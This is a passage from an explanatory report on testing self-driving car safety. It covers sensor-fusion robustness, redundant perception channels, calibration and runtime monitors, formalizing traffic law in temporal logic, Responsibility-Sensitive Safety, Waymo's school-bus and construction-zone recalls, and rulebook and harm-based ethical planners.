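- darkness and overexposure
- fog and snow
- motion blur
- missing camera images
- missing laser points and missing laser beams
- sensors out of alignment in space or in time

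Each kind of damage came in three severities. For fog, these were visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 meters. Robustness is the share of its score on clean data that a detector keeps, averaged over the severities and then over the kinds of damage.

CMT was the most robust of the five detectors tested. Its developers had trained it with one sensor missing at random. SparseFusion came second, helped by separate camera and lidar branches that limit how far damage spreads. TransFusion's performance dropped sharply when the lidar data was damaged, because it starts its search for objects from that data alone.

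*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six fusion detectors against 16 kinds of sensor corruption, including six in which the camera and lidar fail together. On average, the detectors kept between 55% and 67% of their nuScenes detection score (NDS) on clean data. BEVFusion did worst, dropping from 71% to an average of about 39%. Is-Fusion had the best clean score but kept only 62% of it, so clean scores were a poor guide to robustness. Lost camera images or incomplete lidar echoes had little effect alone, but together they lowered scores substantially.

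Reported losses are much smaller for some newer designs. A light version of the detector in *DepthFusion* (2025) lost 4.6 points of NDS and 6.7 points of mAP on nuScenes-C, another damaged version of the dataset. This result can't be compared directly with CMT's in the test by Liu and colleagues, because the kinds of damage differ. According to *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026), nuScenes-C and the related test KITTI-C draw on a set of 27 corruptions.

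A small drop in accuracy when a sensor is removed can also be misleading. In *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025), a fusion detector still reached an mAP of 68.3% without its front camera image. The paper notes that camera faults do less harm than lidar faults because fusion methods rely mainly on lidar. A detector that loses little accuracy without its camera may hardly use it, in which case the camera is a weak backup when the lidar fails.

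Ding and colleagues point out that when a network tightly mixes features from two sensors, bad data from one can corrupt what the other contributes. They separate the features that both sensors should share, such as an object's position, from those that only one can supply. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) adds a module to BEVFusion so that it can cope with one missing or corrupted sensor.

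Neither remedy helps much if both sensors miss the same object. Fog blurs the camera image and also weakens distant laser returns. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that a new fusion detector beat an earlier one in rain but trailed it by 1.9 points in snow, and attributes the shortfall to snow degrading both sensors' data at once.

### When both channels miss the same object

Suppose that a car has two separate perception channels, each of which misses one object in 10,000, and brakes if either channel detects something in its path. If the misses are independent, the chance that both channels miss the same object is

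$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}.$$

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as dense fog. With $p$ as the miss rate and $\beta$ as the shared fraction, the joint rate is

$$\beta p + (1-\beta)^2p^2 = 0.000001 + 0.0000000098 \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

That is about a hundred times worse, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. If engineers then make each channel ten times better but leave $\beta$ at 1%, the joint rate improves only tenfold, rather than the hundredfold it would with independent channels.

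Fog is only one possible shared cause of failure. The van blocks both sensors' view of the woman. Both channels may also share a clock or power supply, or have been trained on labels with the same omissions.

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driving systems, uses two channels in a design called True Redundancy. One uses only cameras, the other uses radar and lidar, and each builds its own picture of the surroundings. The company reasons that the channels will rarely fail together, so it can test each to a modest standard and multiply the failure rates. With the numbers above, testing one channel on about 30,000 objects without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. Showing directly that a combined system misses fewer than one in 100 million would take about 300 million objects.

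The objection is that someone also has to show that the channels fail independently. To keep the joint miss rate within about twice the independent figure, no more than one miss in 10,000 can have a shared cause. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30,000 misses from one channel, none of them shared with the other. At one miss per 10,000 objects, that would require 300 million objects, which eliminates the saving.

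*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, allows for some dependence between channels. It requires only that joint failures be at most a constant factor more common than independence would predict. In the example, that constant is about 100, and two channels are still about a hundred times better than one. There are also physical reasons to expect different failures, since lidar works in the dark and a camera can read colors. I find this a good argument for separate channels, but a weak one for any particular joint failure rate until somebody has measured the constant in fog, snow and glare.

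Separate channels at least make that measurement possible, because a tester can compare their misses. But they also cause more false alarms if either channel can trigger the brakes. If each reports a phantom object once in 10,000 scenes, the car brakes unnecessarily about twice as often as it would with one channel.

### Confidence and calibration

A detector's confidence is useful only if it matches how often the detector is right. Calibration means that of all boxes with a confidence of 90%, about 90% are correct. To check it, a tester sorts $N$ detections into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were correct:

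$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b-\text{average confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of detections in group $b$. Suppose 1,000 boxes have a confidence of 90% and 800 are correct, while another 1,000 have a confidence of 60% and 600 are correct. The calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$. Engineers can usually reduce such an error by rescaling the confidences on recordings that they kept out of training.

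A detector's confidence can be accurate overall but dangerously high for one group of objects. For example, a detector might draw 1,000 boxes with 90% confidence, 900 around cars and 100 around pedestrians. If 840 of the car boxes and 60 of the pedestrian boxes are correct, then 90% of all the boxes are correct, but only 60% of the pedestrian boxes are. Confidences calibrated in clear weather may also be wrong in fog, and an object the detector misses has no box and therefore no confidence.

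Some detectors also estimate the uncertainty in an object's position. If one places a truck 20 meters ahead with a standard deviation of 1 meter, and its errors follow a bell curve, the truck should be between 18 and 22 meters away about 95% of the time. A cautious planner can then brake as if the truck were 18 meters away. Liao and colleagues tested PGD, a camera detector that estimates depth probabilistically. It did well on standard scores but less well on their safety measure, so estimating uncertainty was not enough to ensure a good safety score.

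### Catching implausible outputs

A runtime monitor can check perception's output against the laws of physics and against its own recent history. A pedestrian in plain view cannot vanish in a tenth of a second, so if her bounding box disappears and nothing has moved in front of her, the monitor can keep her last known position and signal the planner to slow down. It can also flag two solid objects in the same place or a car that jumps five meters sideways. Fraunhofer IKS's *Autonomous Driving* recommends cross-checking sensors of different types because they have different weaknesses.

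Tracking software already does part of this work. The tracker that Sadeghi and colleagues used kept an object for up to a second after its last detection. But it was vulnerable to a run of small position errors, which gradually moved the car's tracked position away from its real one. The harmful sequences were fairly likely under a statistical model of the detector's usual errors, so a monitor that looks only for unusual errors could miss them.

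Filtering out false objects takes time. Schreier and colleagues passed an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. At ten frames per second, such a rule delays the response by 0.3 seconds. The hypothetical car already has a half-second delay, so with the added time it would need nearly 13 meters to stop and would hit the woman.

Kang and colleagues, whose label checker appeared earlier, measured how often such alarms are correct in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020). Their checks looked for problems such as objects flickering in and out of video and disagreements between camera and lidar. For every check, at least 88% of the alarms they examined pointed to real errors. That figure does not show how many errors raised no alarm.

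Even a low false-alarm rate can produce frequent false alarms. A monitor that runs ten times per second makes 36,000 checks an hour, and if one in 10,000 is a false alarm, it interrupts the drive 3.6 times an hour. Suppose a dangerous perception error occurs once in 1,000 hours and the monitor detects 90% of these errors. Over 1,000 hours, it would raise about 3,600 false alarms and an average of 0.9 real ones. Braking hard at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind, so when there is still enough room to stop, a gentler first response makes more sense, such as easing off the accelerator while the sensors take new readings.

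## Does the system know the traffic rules and keep them?

A car that perceives the road perfectly can still break the law, as the hypothetical car did when its map was out of date. Its software may lack the relevant rule. It may have the rule but fail to recognize the situation that triggers it, like a driver who overlooks a closure sign. Or it may recognize the situation and still do the wrong thing. To tell these failures apart, engineers need to write the rule in a form that a computer can check against a recording of the drive.

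### Turning a law into a formula

German law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead that they can stop if it brakes suddenly. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated this and other highway rules into temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Slightly simplified, the distance rule is

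$$\mathbf{G}\bigl(\text{lane}\wedge\text{ahead}\wedge\neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,t_c]}\,\text{cutin}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{safe}\bigr).$$

- $\mathbf{G}$ means "always": the part in parentheses must hold at every moment.
- "lane" and "ahead" are true when another vehicle is in the car's lane and in front of it.
- $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", and $\Rightarrow$ means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too".
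- $\mathbf{O}_{[0,t_c]}$ means "at some moment in the last $t_c$ seconds", and "cutin" is true when the other vehicle starts to cut in.
- "safe" is true when the gap is at least the safe distance.

The car must therefore keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, but it has $t_c$ seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, also put exceptions in the premise, the part of the formula before the arrow. They separate writing the formula from defining its terms in measurable quantities.

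Here the term that most needs a meaning is "safe". Suppose both vehicles can brake at $a = 7$ meters per second squared and the car behind responds after $t = 0.5$ seconds. If it travels at speed $v$ and the vehicle ahead at speed $u$, the safe distance is the difference between their stopping distances:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{u^2}{2a}.$$

At 22 and 20 meters per second, that comes to 17 meters. In the invented drive below, the vehicle ahead holds 20 meters per second while the car behind closes in and then slows down.

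| Time (s) | Car's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Safe distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 20 | 17 | +3 |
| 1 | 22 | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| 2 | 22 | 16 | 17 | −1 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | 10 | +5 |

Researchers call this margin the robustness of the rule. Because "always" covers every moment, the score for the whole drive is the lowest margin, so the car broke the rule by 1 meter. A yes-or-no check would give the same result for a shortfall of 10 centimeters as for one of 10 meters. If the other vehicle had started to cut in at second 1 and $t_c$ were 3 seconds, the exception would have applied until second 4 and the car would not have broken the rule.

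The check can also miss violations. If perception misses the vehicle ahead, "ahead" is false, so the premise fails and the computer counts the rule as kept. Engineers can guard against this by evaluating the formula twice, once with the true positions of all vehicles and once with the positions the car estimated. If the car broke the rule according to the true positions but kept it according to the estimated ones, perception missed the condition that triggers the rule. If the car broke the rule in both evaluations, its response was wrong. On public roads, the true positions must come from another source, such as another camera or careful labeling afterward.

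### Words such as "reasonable"

California forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" for the weather, visibility and traffic. Sensors can't measure whether a speed is reasonable, so somebody has to choose a threshold, and a court may later disagree with it.

A project described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) found a way to postpone part of that choice. Its researchers worked with a carmaker, a law firm and BTC Embedded Systems to formalize 111 German rules for highway driving. They wrote two versions of each rule, one that detects only clear compliance and one that detects only clear violations. They programmed checks for some of the rules and ran them on simulated traffic.

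Suppose fog limits the view to 60 meters. Lawyers might agree that a speed is clearly reasonable if the car can stop within 30 meters, and clearly unreasonable if it cannot stop within the full 60. With the same half-second delay and braking as before, speeds up to about 17 meters per second (39 mph) are clearly reasonable, speeds above about 26 meters per second (57 mph) are clearly unreasonable, and speeds in between are left undecided by the formulas.

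The formal method leaves some driving undecided. A developer can keep the car in the range that clearly passes, but this may make it timid. A regulator can choose to act only on clear violations, but will then tolerate a lot of doubtful driving.

### Translating traffic law with language models

Formalizing rules by hand is slow, and traffic law differs between countries and US states, so researchers have tried to automate the work. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system that translates rules from German law and the Vienna Convention, an international road traffic treaty, into temporal logic. With GPT-4 prompted to reason step by step, it was 72.91% accurate. At that rate, it would mistranslate about 30 of the 111 German highway rules.

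GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models may well do better. Researchers are also changing the translation procedure. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) divides it into four stages and produces rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic.

Even with much higher accuracy, the remaining errors would be hard to find, because a grammatical formula can still mean the wrong thing. Suppose a law requires drivers to stop for a school bus and wait, but the translation requires only that they "eventually" stop. A car that drove past the children and stopped at the next corner would pass the check. One remedy is to test each formula on scenes that a lawyer has already judged legal or illegal, especially borderline ones.

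The review also covers systems that use a language model during the drive. The model receives the planner's proposed action, the relevant rules and the current situation, and revises the action if it would break a rule. Engineers then have to test the model's revisions as well as the planner. The model's response time also matters, because a car traveling at 72 km/h covers 20 meters during a one-second delay.

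### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A safe following distance depends on how hard each driver might brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed a formula for this distance that assumes the worst case within stated limits. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and places with a restricted view.

Take two cars in one lane, the rear one at speed $v_r$ and the front one at $v_f$. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$. For a response time $\rho$, the rear car does not react and may even be speeding up at $a_{\max}$. In that time it travels

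$$v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2$$

and reaches a speed of $v_r + \rho a_{\max}$. It then brakes, but perhaps only gently, at $b_{\min}$. The gap must cover everything the rear car travels, including its braking distance, minus the front car's braking distance:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

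Let both cars travel at 20 meters per second (45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a possible acceleration of 2 meters per second squared, and braking of 4 behind and 8 ahead. During the response, the rear car covers 10.25 meters and speeds up to 21 meters per second. It needs another 55.1 meters to stop, while the front car stops in 25. The safe distance is

$$10.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40 \text{ meters}.$$

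That equals the two-second gap many driving instructors teach. Most of that distance comes from assuming that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one. If both braked at 8 m/s², the distance would be about 13 meters.

When the gap becomes too short, RSS requires the rear car to respond within $\rho$ and brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following this lengthwise rule do not collide. It also translates the proved model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and uses the code to find places where a simulation departed from the model.

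The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. On a wet road, the rear car might brake at only 3 meters per second squared instead of 4. Starting 40 meters behind, it would hit the stopped front car at about 10.5 meters per second, or 23 mph. The front car could also stop faster than any brakes allow, for example by hitting a stalled truck. If it stopped instantly, the rear car would need a gap of 65 meters. The formula also assumes that the measured gap and speeds are correct, but the perception system may measure them wrongly.

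Critics also object to the promise that RSS can prevent accidents altogether. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that this promise applies only if every car follows the rules, and human drivers will not. The paper adds that the original proposal states its rules as equations of motion, not in formal logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. The paper supplies a logic of obligations and permissions, in which a car must avoid aggressive driving but may drive assertively.

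Another criticism is that the required gaps are too long for busy traffic. Cars 5 meters long with 40-meter gaps at 20 meters per second amount to about 1,600 cars per lane per hour, and busy US freeways often carry more than 2,000. Other drivers would keep moving into the gaps, and the car would keep slowing down to restore them. An engineer can shorten the distance by assuming the car ahead brakes more gently, but then the guarantee no longer covers a hard stop.

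Defenders of RSS reply that every driver already makes such assumptions, and that the formula at least makes them explicit and open to dispute. Regulators and manufacturers could agree in advance on how hard a car ahead may reasonably brake, and investigators could later check whether a car followed the agreed rules. When other drivers ignore the rules, RSS assigns responsibility for a crash, but it also requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites attempts to fix other weaknesses by adding uncertainty about perception and by calibrating the parameters on recorded human driving.

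This reply is more persuasive about blame than about safety. A car can follow every RSS rule and still crash often if its surroundings regularly violate the model's assumptions. The model is therefore most useful as one claim in a safety case, with separate evidence about tires, road surfaces and how hard real drivers brake.

Standard 2846, published by the engineering society IEEE in 2022, lists the minimum set of assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to take into account, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake or how quickly it may move sideways. The standard does not require a particular formula or set the numerical values, and RSS is one model that can meet it. Two companies could both follow IEEE 2846 and keep very different distances from other road users, so a reviewer would still need to see the values each company uses.

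### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several safety recalls since 2025 because its vehicles broke traffic rules. NHTSA publishes the recall reports, but manufacturers write them, so the explanations are Waymo's.

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Schools in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 such incidents,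 according to an email from NHTSA to Waymo.

Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to get out of the way.

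So the software had the rule, and the cars recognized the bus well enough to stop or begin stopping. The response was wrong because a second rule, about not impeding priority vehicles, overrode the first. A formula for the missing behavior is short. With $\mathbf{U}$ for "until",

$$\mathbf{G}\bigl(\text{stopped}\wedge\text{signals}\;\Rightarrow\;(\text{stopped}\;\mathbf{U}\;\neg\,\text{signals})\bigr),$$

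where "signals" means that the bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature that caused the trouble had existed before August and did no harm until the prediction software changed. Engineers therefore have to rerun rule tests after every release, even if nobody has touched the rules. The simulated buses also have to behave realistically enough to provoke the faulty prediction.

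Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and November 17, 2025. It counted 12 citations connected with the behavior and no collisions.

On January 12, 2026, with the fix in place, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

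Here the car had the rule but was uncertain whether the bus's signals were on, and a human assistant wrongly answered that they were off. A rule check that relied on the car's own information would then have found no violation, even though the cameras on the bus showed that the signals were on. Better software for ranking rules would not have helped, but training the assistants or checking the video a second time before the car moved might have.

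In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations, to investigate whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

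The fix may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and NHTSA may have collected incidents over a much longer period afterward. Outsiders can't compare the incident rates before and after the fix without the total, the dates and the miles driven. The absence of citations is also limited evidence, because a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

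The count also depends on definitions. NHTSA's earlier information request included passing a bus that was preparing to load or unload, as well as one whose stop arm was already out. A developer and a regulator can interpret "preparing" differently. The public record does not yet show whether the later incidents came from the old conflict between rules, unseen signals, wrong remote answers or something else.

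### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the Phoenix cars missed the trigger because they had not recognized the closure signs. The construction was planned, so an up-to-date map could have shown the closure before they reached the ramp. For the Bay Area, Waymo lists as possible causes that the cars failed to recognize the construction zone "and/or" gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a missed trigger, and the second is a wrong response. The report does not break down the seven cars by cause.

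To cover both possibilities, Waymo improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, gave the zones more weight against other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. Waymo resumed freeway trips on June 25, and by June 29 every driverless vehicle had the new software.

It did not prevent further closed-lane incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, citing the recall documents, reports eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that at least one press report gave 3,871, but that is the number from the June recall.

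In mid-November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass a Highway Patrol car. Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. The company attributes the construction-zone incidents to unusual circumstances and reports no collisions or injuries from them. It was still working on a remedy at the end of November, so the cause is not yet settled.

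The encounter with the Highway Patrol is a different kind of problem. The officer was carrying out a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, with no sign, cone or map entry to mark the closure. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by a traffic break after moving to California, but slowing down and staying behind the patrol car anyway.

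The Waymo may have had no rule for traffic breaks, or it may have had one and mistaken the patrol car for an ordinary slow vehicle. Public accounts do not show which. A rule for this one maneuver would be easy to write, but it is harder to write one that covers future improvised police tactics without making the car stop for every vehicle with flashing lights.

### Police hand signals

Waymo's other November recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. A Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The company finished updating the software on November 6, two weeks before it announced the recall.

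The car evidently had a rule about obeying officers and had detected the officer, but it failed when the officer disappeared from view. Waymo's brief account doesn't make clear whether the software failed to retain the instruction or treated the officer's disappearance as permission to go.

A rule that depends on what the car can see at each moment will fail in this way whenever a truck passes in front of the officer. The car has to remember the order to stop and obey it until the officer gives a new one. But the officer may leave while the view is blocked, and the robotaxi would then keep waiting for a new order when it should be following the working traffic light. The car therefore needs another way to decide that the order has ended, such as a clear view of the empty intersection or an answer from a remote assistant. The mistaken "No" in Austin is a reason to test that answer as carefully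 as the software.

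## How are decisions judged when risks must be traded off?

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses because one rule overrode another. Everyone agrees which rule should have taken priority there, but many conflicts in ordinary driving have less obvious answers. For example, when a cyclist is riding slowly along a narrow road with a solid center line, the car behind can cross the line to give the cyclist room, squeeze past within its lane, or follow at the cyclist's speed.

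*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) points out that society accepts breaking most road rules if the alternative is a collision. A tester who fails a car for every broken rule will therefore fail some good driving. Testers need to know which rule a car should break when it can't follow them all.

### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used in its cars. Each rule in a rulebook is a formula that scores how badly a path breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, so a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. Engineers then rank the rules. When every rule has its own rank, the planner compares two paths on the highest-ranked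 rule where their scores differ and prefers the one with the lower score.

In the cyclist example, suppose no traffic is coming the other way and the rulebook ranks its priorities in this order: avoiding collisions, leaving 1.5 meters of clearance, staying behind the solid line, and avoiding delay.

| Path | Collision | Clearance shortfall | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 s |
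| Squeeze past | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 0.6 m | 0 |

All three paths tie on collisions. The clearance rule eliminates squeezing past the cyclist, and the line rule eliminates crossing the line, so the car follows the cyclist. If delay ranked above the line rule, the car would cross the line. If clearance ranked last instead, the car would squeeze past.

With a strict ranking, no delay, however long, justifies crossing the line by even a centimeter. Engineers can add a higher-ranked rule that applies only after, say, a minute of delay. They can also give two rules the same rank and add their scores, but then somebody has to decide how many seconds of delay are worth a meter over the line.

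Censi and colleagues tried different rankings of clearance and lane keeping on a research car. When clearance ranked higher, the car crossed the lane boundary to pass a stationary vehicle. When lane keeping ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and passed closer.

In another experiment, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 meters ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path left more room to brake. When avoiding at-fault collisions ranked higher, it stayed in its lane, which reduced the car's blame, but hit the vehicle coming the wrong way at a higher speed. They argue that regulators should set such priorities after public debate instead of leaving them to engineers alone.

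NuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules, and the company estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalized 19 rules and arranged them in ranked groups. Across 92 scenarios, the resulting choices between pairs of paths matched people's preferences 80.9% of the time. That is close to the practical maximum, since the typical participant agreed with the participants' collective preference only about 84% of the time.

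When several pedestrians came close to the car, an evasive maneuver scored higher under the rulebook because it increased clearance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the lack of clearance. The rulebook's preferences also depended on how its rules were defined. Chang and colleagues changed 69 of them just by checking whether the car's center, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the road.

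### Calculating expected harm

A ranking of rules is less useful when two legal paths differ mainly in who bears the risk. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner for such choices. It generates many candidate paths and estimates, for each path and each road user, the risk

$$R = p \times H,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a collision and $H$ is the harm on a scale from 0 to 1. If a collision lasts several moments in the forecast, the planner uses the highest value of $R$.

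Harm depends mainly on how abruptly a person's speed changes. For a road user of mass $m$ who collides with one of mass $M$ at a relative speed $u$, the change in speed $D$ and the harm are

$$D=\frac{M}{m+M}\,u, \qquad H=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(k_0+k_1D)}}.$$

The relative speed depends on the angle between the two paths, and $k_0$ depends on where the impact occurs. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants $k_0$ and $k_1$ to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The calculation does not use age or gender. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary cyclist at 10 meters per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 meters per second and the car's by only 0.6. A planner that minimizes only its own passengers' risk therefore gives almost no weight to the cyclist's risk.

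The planner rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk unless no other is available. It then adds the costs of risk, discomfort and lost time for each remaining path and takes the cheapest. The risk cost is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R.$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk over all road users.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- $J_M$ is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power $\gamma$.
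- $J_R$ is a discount for road users who created the risk, for example by breaking a traffic rule.
- The weights $w$ set how much each principle counts.

In a hypothetical case, a self-driving car must choose between two paths. Path A puts only a cyclist at risk, with an expected harm of 10 in a million. Path B puts only the three people in another car at risk, with an expected harm of 4 in a million each. Minimizing total harm favors A, because its total is 10 in a million and B's is 12. Protecting the worst-off person favors B, because nobody bears more than 4 in a million. Equal treatment also favors B, because expected harm differs between any two of the four people by an average of 2 in a million, compared with 5 for A.

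The choice of path also depends on how the planner counts people. If it treats the other car as a single road user, the total for path B drops to 4 and minimizing total harm favors B as well. Because $J_M$ ignores probability, it can favor a different path from a rule that protects whoever bears the most risk. Suppose the cyclist has a 20-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.5, and each occupant has a 5-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.8. The expected harms are still 10 and 4, but $J_M$ now favors A.

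Equal weights also do not give the terms equal influence, because $J_M$ is between 0 and 1 before $\gamma$ is applied, while the risks here are a few millionths. Shrinking a harm of 0.5 to about one in a million would require $\gamma = 20$.

In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner, with equal weights, against a selfish planner and one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car faced about the same risk under their planner as under the selfish one, while the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were significantly lower. The simulated crashes supported this less clearly, because pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under both planners. The researchers attribute this to an imprecise risk model and the small number of crashes. They left out the responsibility discount because the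 simulated road users did not react to the car.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that this planner estimates risk only from the car's own point of view. A car passing through another driver's blind spot may detect that it has enough room, but the other driver doesn't know it is there. Their planner therefore also estimates how predictable the car's path would be to others.

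In 683 simulated scenarios, Tolksdorf and colleagues compared a planner that balanced the car's point of view with those of other road users against one that considered only the car's. Balancing them raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that considered only the others' point of view did worst overall because it put too much risk on its own car. These percentages measure estimated risk, not injuries. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and the other road users again did not react.

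### Whose risk should count most?

Utilitarians defend minimizing total harm because they hold that everyone's injuries matter equally. Someone who did not know whether they would be the cyclist or one of the car's occupants would face a lower average risk with path A. Philosophers influenced by John Rawls give priority to the worst-off instead. They can argue that three small reductions in the occupants' risk do not justify giving the cyclist two and a half times any occupant's risk.

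In 2017, Germany's federal ethics commission allowed carmakers to program cars to reduce the overall number of injuries, but it prohibited offsetting victims against one another in an unavoidable crash or choosing between them by personal features such as age. A general policy of reducing injuries may therefore be acceptable even though a calculation that selects a particular victim is not. The commission did not specify in its rules whether a choice between small risks counts as general injury reduction or as selecting a victim.

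In 2020, the European Commission's expert group on connected and automated vehicles treated dilemmas as extreme cases of risk management. As Geisslinger and colleagues describe its recommendations, no single principle for distributing risk is enough, and pedestrians and cyclists should be protected about as well as other road users. This gives some support to path B, though the group did not specify how much weight to give fairness relative to total harm.

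Much of the early debate concerned versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Critics object that such cases distract from ordinary risk because they assume that it is certain who will die and too late to brake, whereas a real car's planning software repeatedly chooses between small, uncertain risks. Suppose passing cyclists half a meter closer causes one extra serious injury in every 10 million passes. A fleet that makes 50 million passes a year would then cause, on average, five extra serious injuries a year in ordinary driving.

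Censi and colleagues take the opposite view, that trolley problems are something a self-driving car has to "solve in a split second". These cases help reveal conflicts between principles, and the same conflicts arise in choosing between paths A and B, where the risks are a few in a million. But for a tester with limited time, how much room the car leaves when passing cyclists is much more useful evidence than its choice of whom to hit.

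### Choosing and weighting scenarios

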